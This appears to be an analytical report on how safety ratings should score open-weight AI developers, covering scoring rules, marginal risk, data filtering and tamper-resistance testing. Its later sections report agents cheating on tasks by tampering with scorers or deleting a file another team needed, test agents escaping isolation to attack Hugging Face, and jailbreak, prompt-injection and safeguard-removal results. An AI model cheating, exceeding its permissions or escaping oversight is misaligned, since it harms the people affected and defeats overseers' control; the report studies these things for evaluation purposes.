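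Dropping the missing criteria is equivalent to guessing that the developer would meet them at the same rate as the others. In this example the developer meets four of the seven criteria that apply, so the rater in effect credits it with 1.7 of the missing three, giving 5.7 out of 10. The guess may be poor, because a developer can be good at documenting its models and bad at dealing with misuse.

It also leaves the two developers with scores on different sets of criteria. The rater could instead compare them on the seven criteria that apply to both. If the closed developer's five successes include none of the three criteria that the rater removed, it meets five of the shared seven and scores 71%. If they include all three, it meets only two and scores 29%. The open-weight developer scores 57% either way, so it could be well behind or well ahead, and the rater cannot tell which from the original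 totals.

The FMTI's real scores can show the same effect. In 2025, OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek scored 32. On the 12 indicators for usage and impact, OpenAI earned two points and DeepSeek earned none. If the rater dropped those 12 for DeepSeek alone, DeepSeek would have 32 points out of 88, or 36.4%, and would overtake OpenAI. If the rater dropped them for both companies, OpenAI would have 33 out of 88, or 37.5%, and would lead again. If the rater instead gave DeepSeek full credit on all 12, it would have 44 points and would pass Google, at 41, as well as OpenAI. DeepSeek should not get the exemption anyway, because it has an app and an API and so could answer many of these questions.

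### What each rule rewards

Counting inapplicable criteria as failures penalizes developers for publishing weights. In the ten-criterion example, an open-weight developer could never score above 70% unless it stopped publishing weights. The incentive is perverse for a question about stored conversations, since a developer with no user data might raise its score by starting to collect some and then writing a policy about it.

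The rule is easier to defend for monitoring. A company chooses to publish its weights, knowing that it will not be able to watch how people use the copies. Raters already hold closed developers to their choice in a similar way. The FMTI gives a point for publishing weights and still applies that indicator to companies that keep theirs private. In 2023, the index's team told EleutherAI that publishing weights helped a developer to earn six indicators, but the critics found that OpenAI's closed GPT-4 had earned five of the six. Those indicators therefore did little to make up for any points that open developers lost elsewhere. Whether a loss of monitoring should count as a safety failing depends on how much danger the release adds.

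Dropping the criteria invites the opposite objection, that it rewards a developer for giving up the ability to monitor misuse. Suppose that the closed developer in the example, which meets five of ten criteria, decides to publish its weights, and that the three criteria which then stop applying all concern monitoring. The effect depends on how well it was monitoring before:

| Monitoring criteria met before publishing weights | Score before | Score if the rater drops the three | Score if the rater gives full credit |
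|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 50% | 5/7 = 71% | 8/10 = 80% |
| 1 of 3 | 50% | 4/7 = 57% | 7/10 = 70% |
| 2 of 3 | 50% | 3/7 = 43% | 6/10 = 60% |
| 3 of 3 | 50% | 2/7 = 29% | 5/10 = 50% |

The objection is therefore right only about developers that monitored badly, since dropping the criteria lowers the scores of those that monitored well. A developer's score rises whenever it did worse on the dropped criteria than on the rubric as a whole. This is unfortunate in a safety rating, because the company that was doing least about misuse gains the most.

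Readers may misunderstand the score. A buyer who sees 71% may assume that the developer does fairly well at everything on the list, even though nobody is watching for misuse of the downloaded copies. This is a more realistic problem than a company giving away an expensive model to gain a few points, which seems unlikely.

Giving full credit for criteria that do not apply makes this problem worse, because publishing weights can then never lower a developer's score, and every monitoring criterion that the developer used to fail becomes a pass. Full credit makes sense only when avoiding an activity gives at least as much protection as the criterion requires, as when a developer never collects users' conversations. Even then, a rater may prefer to drop the criterion, because having no user data avoids one risk but is little evidence that the developer manages its other risks well.

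Asking developers to state that an activity does not exist, as the FMTI's team did, discourages silence and takes an honest developer very little effort. But it favours developers with someone available to read the list of criteria and reply. Raters could reduce that advantage by sending each developer a short list of the criteria that seem not to apply and asking it to correct any mistakes. They would still have to check the replies, because a company with a hosted service might describe only its downloadable models.

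Replacement is the only one of the four rules that still requires an open-weight developer to address the danger. For example, a rater might ask for more demanding tests before release instead of monitoring after it, much as Stelling and colleagues accept either in-house or commissioned testing. The developer can then improve its score through its own work, without changing its release strategy.

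Choosing replacements that are about as demanding as the originals is difficult. In the ten-criterion example, the open-weight developer would score 70% if it met all three replacements and 40% if it met none, so a rater could change its score by up to 30 percentage points by making them easier or harder. Developers would have an interest in arguing for easy ones. The rater can limit this by writing the replacements before looking at anyone's scores and explaining which danger each one addresses. The choice of replacements depends on which precautions a developer can take before it publishes weights.

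None of these rules suits every missing answer. If a developer does not carry out the activity a criterion covers, and the danger is therefore absent, the rater can reasonably drop the criterion once this is clear. If the danger remains but the developer can no longer observe it, a replacement criterion is better, because dropping the original would hide the danger. If the developer could have answered and did not, it should get zero. A company such as DeepSeek may need two versions of the same criterion, the ordinary one for its chat service and a replacement for its downloadable weights.

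Raters could also publish how many criteria they treated as inapplicable to each developer, and the score under a different rule for those criteria. In the ten-criterion example, a reader who saw "57%, or 40% if inapplicable criteria count as failures" would know that the developer led a rival at 50% only because the rater excluded those criteria. Outsiders cannot work this out for FLI's AI Safety Index, because one reviewer might treat missing monitoring as a failure while another ignores it, and the published average would not show the difference.

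## Whether publishing weights should lower a safety score

A developer that publishes its weights earns a point on the FMTI, because people outside the company can then examine the model. In FLI's AI Safety Index, the same decision is more likely to lower its score. The index has no indicator for publishing weights, although a reviewer might count it as support for outside safety research. Two of its 37 indicators are hard for an open-weight developer to satisfy. One covers how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model and can also make it stop refusing dangerous requests. The other covers watermarking, which adds a hidden signal that identifies text or images as AI-made. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can retrain it, and can often switch off the watermark too.

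Both indicators belong to FLI's domain on current harms, where the grades don't show a heavy penalty for openness. On FLI's grade scale, the five American-owned companies average about 1.5 in that domain, and the four that mainly publish their weights average about 1.0. The gap is wider in risk assessment, which covers testing that a developer can do regardless of its release strategy. The averages there are 1.8 and zero. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, above Meta (D-) and xAI (F), which keep their best models closed.

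The current harms domain has seven other indicators, and good results on those may have hidden a loss on fine-tuning. But the domain counts for only a sixth of the composite score. Even if the two indicators lowered every open-weight company's current harms grade by a full point, each company's total would fall by 0.17, much less than the 1.14 gap between the two groups.

In SaferAI's rubric, Stelling and colleagues look for containment measures, which keep a model from being stolen or copying itself out, and deployment measures, such as filters, monitoring and training the model to refuse. They also give credit for assurance processes, which supply positive evidence of safety where the other measures fall short. Publishing the weights ends containment and leaves only the deployment measures that are part of the model itself. Assurance evidence can still hold if it shows that the model can't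 do the dangerous task.

Meta still counted as an open-weight developer in 2025, and it scored 20% on treating risks; the median was 21%. But a company can earn credit for treating risks just by promising to withhold a dangerous model, while it continues to publish models it considers safe.

### What a developer gives up

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, as FLI recounts. Anthropic could comply because it had kept the weights and sold only access. If it had published them, the order would not have affected copies on other people's computers. The simplest argument for a penalty is that open-weight developers mostly can't correct a mistake after release, as closed developers can.

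A developer that publishes weights also loses control of the model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety. It adds that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public. A company can put filters around a model it runs as a service, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave those filters out and train away the model's remaining safety behavior.

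The developer also cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of the model. FLI credits OpenAI for its regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. Anyone writing such a report about a downloaded model would have to rely on crimes that have already come to light.

Even a careful developer might test a model thoroughly, release it in good faith and learn a year later that it is good at something dangerous that nobody thought to test. A closed developer can then add a filter the same day. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the original are the least likely to switch.

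How much these losses matter depends on what the model can do, and open-weight models are getting close to the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that closed models have consistently been the most capable on its evaluations. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber abilities. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

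If that lag persists, a cyber ability that first appears in a closed product will be available in a downloadable model about half a year later. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026, for as little as $50 a run according to FLI. Defenders can use those months to fix the flaws such a model finds, but once a model with the same ability can be downloaded, nobody can restrict who uses it.

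### What other people gain

The same loss of control benefits everyone else. AISI notes that organisations can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to its developer, and can adapt it to their own tasks. They can also rely on it, since the developer can't alter or withdraw it. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines, for example, removes a privacy risk that a closed developer can only promise to manage. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights.

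Defenders of open models also worry about concentrated power. Mistral told Axios that it saw a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The view has organised support, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an open letter on the importance of open-weight models. On this view, a rating that deducts points for publishing weights counts the danger of misuse but ignores the danger that a few companies, or the governments that can give them orders, will control a technology everyone depends on.

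These benefits don't necessarily belong in a safety score. A car's crash-test rating doesn't improve because the car is cheap, even though cheap cars help many people. By that reasoning, adaptability and low cost should stay out of the score, while outside scrutiny should count to the extent that it makes models safer. Privacy should count too, since FLI already treats user privacy as a safety matter. Concentration of power is the hardest to place. It is a safety concern for anyone who fears that a company or government will misuse very capable AI, but one developer's decision to publish a model probably has very little effect on it.

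The benefit of scrutiny also depends on the alternative. A closed developer could give researchers supervised access to its weights, which would allow some of the same research without a public release. But the developer would choose the researchers and could withdraw access from any who embarrassed it.

Closed models are not reliably safe either, which weakens the case for a penalty based on openness alone. The research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four closed models and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two held while the other two failed at very little cost to the attacker. Semafor mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. Keeping weights private also did not prevent agents that OpenAI was testing internally from escaping their isolated environment and attacking the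 model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

### How to estimate marginal risk

The strongest defence of many open releases is that they add little to the harm people can already do with existing models, tools and information. This added risk is called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), several of whom also work on the FMTI, set out a six-step method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The steps are easiest to follow with an example, such as criminals who use a model to write emails that trick employees into revealing passwords.

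1. Describe the threat precisely, including who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate the risk without the release. Criminals already write such emails by hand, from templates and with older models.
3. Take account of existing defences, such as spam filters and logins that require a second device.
4. Measure how much the new model adds to what criminals can achieve against those defences.
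5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same model.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Suppose that 30 in every 10,000 fraudulent emails succeed today, and that 33 would succeed if criminals had the new model. The marginal risk is 3 in 10,000. Blaming the release for all 33 would exaggerate its effect elevenfold, but the extra three still count even though fraud already exists. The total harm also depends on how many emails criminals send, and a cheap model might increase that number even if each email is no more convincing.

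Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the method to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. This left open whether the risk was small or large, so there was no good evidence at the time for either a penalty or an exemption. Models have become far more capable since.

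How much risk an open release appears to add depends heavily on the baseline chosen in step 2. A closed model with the same abilities, which a defender of the release may cite, is equally available only to people who can get past its filters and avoid being banned. If the closed model is well protected, the better baseline is the most dangerous model that a misuser could already download. If open-weight models are about half a year behind closed ones, the new model that advances the open frontier adds the most risk, and a similar one released a month later adds much less.

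The method fails more seriously when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Imagine that a rater accepts any release that raises the total risk by no more than 5%, and that developers publish ten models in turn, each of which raises it by 4%:

| Release | Total risk (100 before any release) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 104 | 4% | 4% |
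| 2nd | 108 | 4% | 8% |
| 5th | 122 | 4% | 22% |
| 10th | 148 | 4% | 48% |

Every release passes, and the total risk rises by almost half. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in safety frameworks that measure risk against competitors' models, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has one too. The code exempts developers from their commitment to secure a model's weights if a more capable model is already available for download. This is sensible for a single model, since a thief would gain little, but each stronger open release widens the exemption for all other developers.

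A rater could instead fix the baseline at a certain date, in which case the second release in the table would fail. But a developer that published an ordinary model years later would then take the blame for risks that others had created. A moving baseline measures what a developer added, which matters for grading its conduct, while a fixed one measures how much the whole field has changed since the chosen date. A rater could publish results for both, and could treat models released within a few weeks of each other as one release, so that two developers cannot each excuse themselves by pointing to the other.

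A developer should not get credit for testing it didn't do, even if its model's marginal risk is very low. A company that copies a rival's abilities and publishes the weights without any checks may add little danger, but only by luck, and its next model may be more capable than any that already exists.

### Penalising openness or penalising danger

A flat penalty takes the same number of points from every developer that publishes weights. A conditional penalty depends on how dangerous the published model is once someone has removed its safeguards. If *p* is the largest penalty and *d* is the danger on a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules are

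*flat: score = other points − p*

*conditional: score = other points − p × d*

With a maximum penalty of 20 points, a small model for summarising documents, with a danger of 0.05, would lose 1 point under the conditional rule. A model close to the frontier in cyber abilities, with a danger of 0.8, would lose 16. Both would lose 20 under the flat rule, which would put pressure on the small model's developer to withdraw an almost harmless model. The conditional rule also gives developers a reason to test their models, as long as the rater assumes a high value of *d* for a capable model that nobody has tested; otherwise, a developer could get a better score by not testing.

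Measuring *d* requires separating a model's ability from its caution. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* scores capability and safety separately, and finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are much more capable than other models but about equally safe. Its results also vary within both groups of developers. Risk fell for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen after an early spike, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's closed Grok models. For a model with published weights, the capability score should count more than the safety score, because someone misusing the model can remove much of its caution and keep its ability.

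The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but a developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold.

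| Duty under the AI Act | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
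| Evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Not required | Required |

The law favours openness below the threshold and is formally neutral above it. It never adds a duty because a developer publishes weights. In practice, the neutral rules may burden open-weight developers more, because they have fewer ways to reduce a risk after release. The Act's preamble gives this difficulty as a reason for developers to notify the authorities early about powerful models they plan to release openly.

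The threshold uses computing power as a rough proxy for ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power. Many open-weight models also fall outside the exemption because their licences restrict commercial use or cap the number of users. A safety rater has more freedom than a legislator and can test models for dangerous abilities instead of relying on the law's count of computing operations.

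### The tests of December 2026

Two organisations launched new model ratings on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst, but the figures on one of the main tests show this less clearly.

That test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task, such as by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

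| Models | Weights | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The seven best models were all closed, but so were the two worst, and the best open-weight model cheated less often than the worst Gemini 4 model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot as makers of the open-weight models near the bottom. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 25 scenarios. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is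 1.2% to 7.8%.

An agent cheats because of how its developer trained it, and the developer could have trained it differently before publishing the weights. Openness therefore doesn't explain these results. A rater can mark a model down for cheating without deducting more because its weights are public.

Other results in the tracker bear more directly on misuse. Gray Swan held a public competition in November in which 4,508 people tried to make 26 models break their rules, and they succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. Of the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break (0.3% of attempts) and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest (11.4%). Nemotron also did very badly on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports a 94.3% success rate for attackers over 15 attempts.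 A company that deploys Nemotron without extra protection should take these numbers seriously, though one model cannot represent all open-weight developers.

The other new rating comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that its index covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether models still refuse when a user tries common tricks. Each model faces harmful requests and similar harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score highest. The score is a weighted average of how often the model refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with refusals counting for more. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

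Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models on local machines, without the additional programs, called safety classifiers, that screen requests and answers in many services. This puts a complete product on one side and a bare model on the other. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of harmful requests by itself, and that a service adds a filter that catches three-quarters of those the model would have answered. In general, if the model refuses a share *m* and the filter catches a share *f* of the rest, the service blocks

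*m + (1 − m) × f*

which here is 95%. If one developer sells this model as a service and another publishes an identical one, the index would record 95% for the first and 80% for the second.

Artificial Analysis defends the design as a simulation of what a motivated person could do with each model. The design is right for that purpose, because someone who wants help with a crime will choose the copy without filters. It suits a business customer less well, because a bank that adds a good filter, as Mistral says its customers can, gets something closer to 95%.

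Even the local test understates the risk from a determined misuser, because it leaves the model's built-in safeguards in place. A complete assessment would report results for three versions: the developer's service with its filters, the weights as published, and the weights after testers have tried to remove the safeguards. Researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, did part of this when they tested 23 open-weight and four closed models for terrorist misuse. They included two versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, alongside the standard versions. They asked single questions with no follow-up, so they treat every figure as a lower bound.

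How a rater tested an open-weight model affects whether a separate penalty for publishing its weights is fair. If the rater tested the model without filters, the score already reflects part of the danger of publishing it, and subtracting more points for openness would penalize the developer twice for the same weakness. If the rater tested only the developer's own filtered service, the score doesn't cover the downloadable copies, and some deduction is easier to defend.

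### The charge of commercial interest

Some supporters of open models suspect that closed laboratories promote strict safety standards because those standards hurt cheaper rivals. The motive is plausible, since a company that sells access to a model can lose customers when someone publishes a comparable one. A low safety grade gives cautious buyers or regulators a reason to avoid the published model.

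The charge could be true even if everyone involved is honest. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because it was good for business. People who sincerely fear AI misuse could likewise end up supporting rules that suit the largest closed companies.

A standard can also favour closed developers by accident. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, built from defences that developers already use in their products. This is a reasonable way to show that hosted services can meet the standard. But if a rater applied it to downloadable models, it would require some protections that only the operator of a service can maintain.

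The raters have ties to a range of AI developers. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, although Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places on the cheating test. Gray Swan is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open-weight model did poorly. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to draw up the list of risks behind its index, and its other supporters include AI21 and Hugging Face, which have published open models.

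Open-weight developers have commercial interests too. Mistral sells its models to businesses that want control over them, and Nvidia sells chips that people use to run downloaded models. A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, whether it comes from Mistral, Nvidia or OpenAI.

The published results don't fit well with the charge that safety ratings are built to protect closed companies, since xAI received an F and Grok and Gemini models placed at the bottom of a test. The weaker charge that ratings favor OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to dismiss. Those two companies lead both FLI's table and Gray Swan's cheating test, and many of the practices that raters reward are ones they developed for their own hosted products. Raters can answer this charge by publishing enough for others to check their work. Gray Swan releases its results for each model and environment, but outsiders have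 to take some of the method on trust because it keeps the test items private to prevent developers from training on them.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a human uplift trial, which FLI already asks about. In this kind of controlled trial, people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. To isolate the effect of publishing weights, researchers would need three groups of similar people. The first would use only what is already available, including older open-weight models. The second would use the new model through a service with its usual filters, and the third would use the new model's weights after experts had removed the safeguards.

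If the groups succeeded 10%, 12% and 25% of the time, the service would add 2 percentage points of risk and the published weights would add 15. Publishing would account for the 13-point difference, and a penalty could be proportional to it. If the last two groups did about equally well, there would be no case for an openness penalty, because either the model adds little or the service's filters don't work. If the filters don't work, the closed developer should lose as many points as the open one. Researchers would have to repeat the trial for each kind of threat and as the available models improve.

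Records of real misuse would also help, but a count of known incidents will tend to make closed models look worse than they are relative to open-weight models, because closed developers can find and report some of the abuse on their services. Investigators could reduce this bias by starting from crimes and tracing which tools were used, and by dividing the number of incidents by an estimate of how much people use each kind of model.

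Supporters of open weights could strengthen their case by counting the serious flaws that outside researchers found only because they had the weights, and checking how many of these findings led to safer models. If supervised access to closed models produces as many useful findings, publishing weights adds little in this respect. If it produces far fewer, raters would have a reason to give credit for openness even while they deduct points for the danger of a particular release.

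## What an open-weight release can be graded on

An open-weight developer has to do most of its safety work before release because it controls little afterwards. Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators, including those on dangerous-capability tests, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws, apply to open-weight developers unchanged. Criteria about monitoring users or banning accounts need replacements, which a rater can find by examining each stage of a release, from choosing training data to correcting mistakes.

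Few models need the complete set. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability and risk to assess as one group. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.ai. This guide would demand the most from models that surpass the best closed ones and only light checks from those well behind.

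### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge from a huge collection of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A developer can remove hazardous material from the collection beforehand, such as papers on making viruses more infectious, so that the model contains much less of that knowledge. Training a finished model to refuse questions about viruses leaves the knowledge in the model, and someone with the weights can extract it.

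*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The team, from EleutherAI and AISI, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some with filtering and some without. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by searching for terms common in dual-use biology. On harmless questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, the filtered models scored at chance in one format and below the unfiltered model in another. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

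The researchers then trained the finished models on the kind of material that had been filtered out, to test how easily someone could restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were originally trained on, and anyone able to run 10,000 steps could probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since even the harmless dataset they used, together with similar datasets and their test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

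A filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. A second defence prevented this, but no defence they tried held up against further training combined with such a passage. Filtering seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost any source.

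Newer studies suggest that filtering could become stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as their stand-in and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual tokens left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

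Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. Restoring that knowledge in a model with 1 billion parameters took over 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone. However, these models are much smaller than Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, and results for medical knowledge may not hold for weapons knowledge. Whether the findings carry over to models trained on proteins is also an open question, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

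OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found no substantial difference on biology tests. A model can probably still learn plenty from the remaining text, so a rater should ask how much a developer removed and what difference it made.

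Filtering is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Hazardous abilities can also appear after pretraining. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2, including a large jump in cyber ability, to later training on the same base model.

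A developer should get full credit for filtering its training data if it names the hazards it filtered out, reports how much data it removed and shows that the model still lacks the hazardous knowledge after someone tries to restore it. It should get partial credit if it describes the filter without measuring the effect, and none if it only gives a general assurance that its data is clean. Outsiders rarely see the training data, but they can download an open-weight model and test it for hazardous knowledge. The evidence that filtering reduces risk is fairly good for specialised science and weak for cybersecurity.

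### Testing the model as a misuser could change it

Safety tests often measure only whether the released model refuses harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) shows how little this reveals about what a determined misuser could do. It tests nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack that preserved at least 90% of its general ability. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but OpenAI also reduced refusals to nearly zero in the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

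A developer's claim that its model resists tampering needs outside confirmation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inventors of tamper-resistance defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

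In a worst-case test, evaluators assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and they measure how dangerous it could then become. OpenAI ran the best-documented one before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Its staff made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as capable in biology and cyberattacks as they could make them. They then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with open-weight models from China.

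In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. In cyber, it scored below o3 on every test and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them much.

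Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with rivals, which is that OpenAI did not alter the Chinese models in the same way. It therefore underestimated how dangerous those models could become and probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. OpenAI also didn't put the filtered biology documents back, so a patient attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did. Any such test gives only a lower limit on the danger, and a release a year later needs a new test.

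For full credit, a developer should test altered versions of its model in every area where the model might cause severe harm, and publish the scores with comparisons to older open-weight models. It should get partial credit if it reports the dangerous abilities of only the released version, or if it tests altered versions but publishes only its conclusion. It should get no credit for reporting only refusal rates. Scores from altered versions are good evidence of how dangerous a model is, but testing prevents harm only if a bad result can stop the release.

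### Outside review and a written threshold

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in a reassuring result. Outside testers can reduce that problem if they have enough access and finish before release. A rater can check whether the developer names the testers, what they tested and whether their results are public. A release that meets all these conditions deserves full credit, while one with unnamed testers or unpublished results deserves partial credit. Nobody has measured how much harm outside testing prevents, but it makes the other evidence more believable.

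A second set of test results also helps. In July 2026 the US and UK government AI institutes tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of a benchmark called ExploitBench. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never managed the most severe kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. In Z.ai's own run, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 on the same benchmark, because that score includes partial progress. Both results may be right, but either one alone could mislead a reader.

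Before testing starts, the developer should also write down which results would lead it to keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues suggest three zones. The developer can release a green model freely, must restrict or phase in access to a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. They would set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Tse and colleagues place a model in a zone by an overall judgement of its abilities, its likely misusers, the settings in which people will run it and society's ability to cope, so two careful raters could put the same model in different zones. A threshold is easier to check if it is a score on a specific test. OpenAI, for instance, uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile as a warning level on one of its biology tests. A developer could promise to keep a model's weights private if an altered version of the model scores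 above that level.

A rule of that sort should get full credit if it names a person or committee to apply it. A promise to withhold "dangerous" models without defining "dangerous" should get partial credit, and having no written rule should get none. The threshold should also include an absolute limit, because small increases can add up over many releases, a problem Wallace and colleagues also raise. A threshold is evidence of lower risk only to the extent that the developer has a record of keeping to it.

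### At release and afterwards

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as a hosted service and held back the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, Z.ai then widened access through its own services, and it released the weights last. This gave outsiders some time to find problems while Z.ai could still change its plans.

TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported at launch that the model's weights would follow in two weeks, after more safety evaluation. When a developer announces a release date before it has the results, it is hard to tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release. The American company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its Inkling model on the first day, but set a condition instead of a date for the smaller Inkling-Small. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) reports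 that the company promised those weights once testing was complete.

Licences are easy to check but do little to stop criminals, who will ignore them. GLM-5.2's MIT licence and Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence don't restrict misuse. Even when a licence does, people who upload modified copies of a model don't always keep the restrictions. Licences matter more to researchers. Casper and colleagues found that some open-weight developers use legal terms that discourage good-faith testing of safeguards.

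Developers can also publish safety tools next to the weights. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released separate models that screen requests and answers, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to build its own. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an AI agent has permission to do. Good instructions for setting those permissions may therefore help a customer as much as a screening model does.

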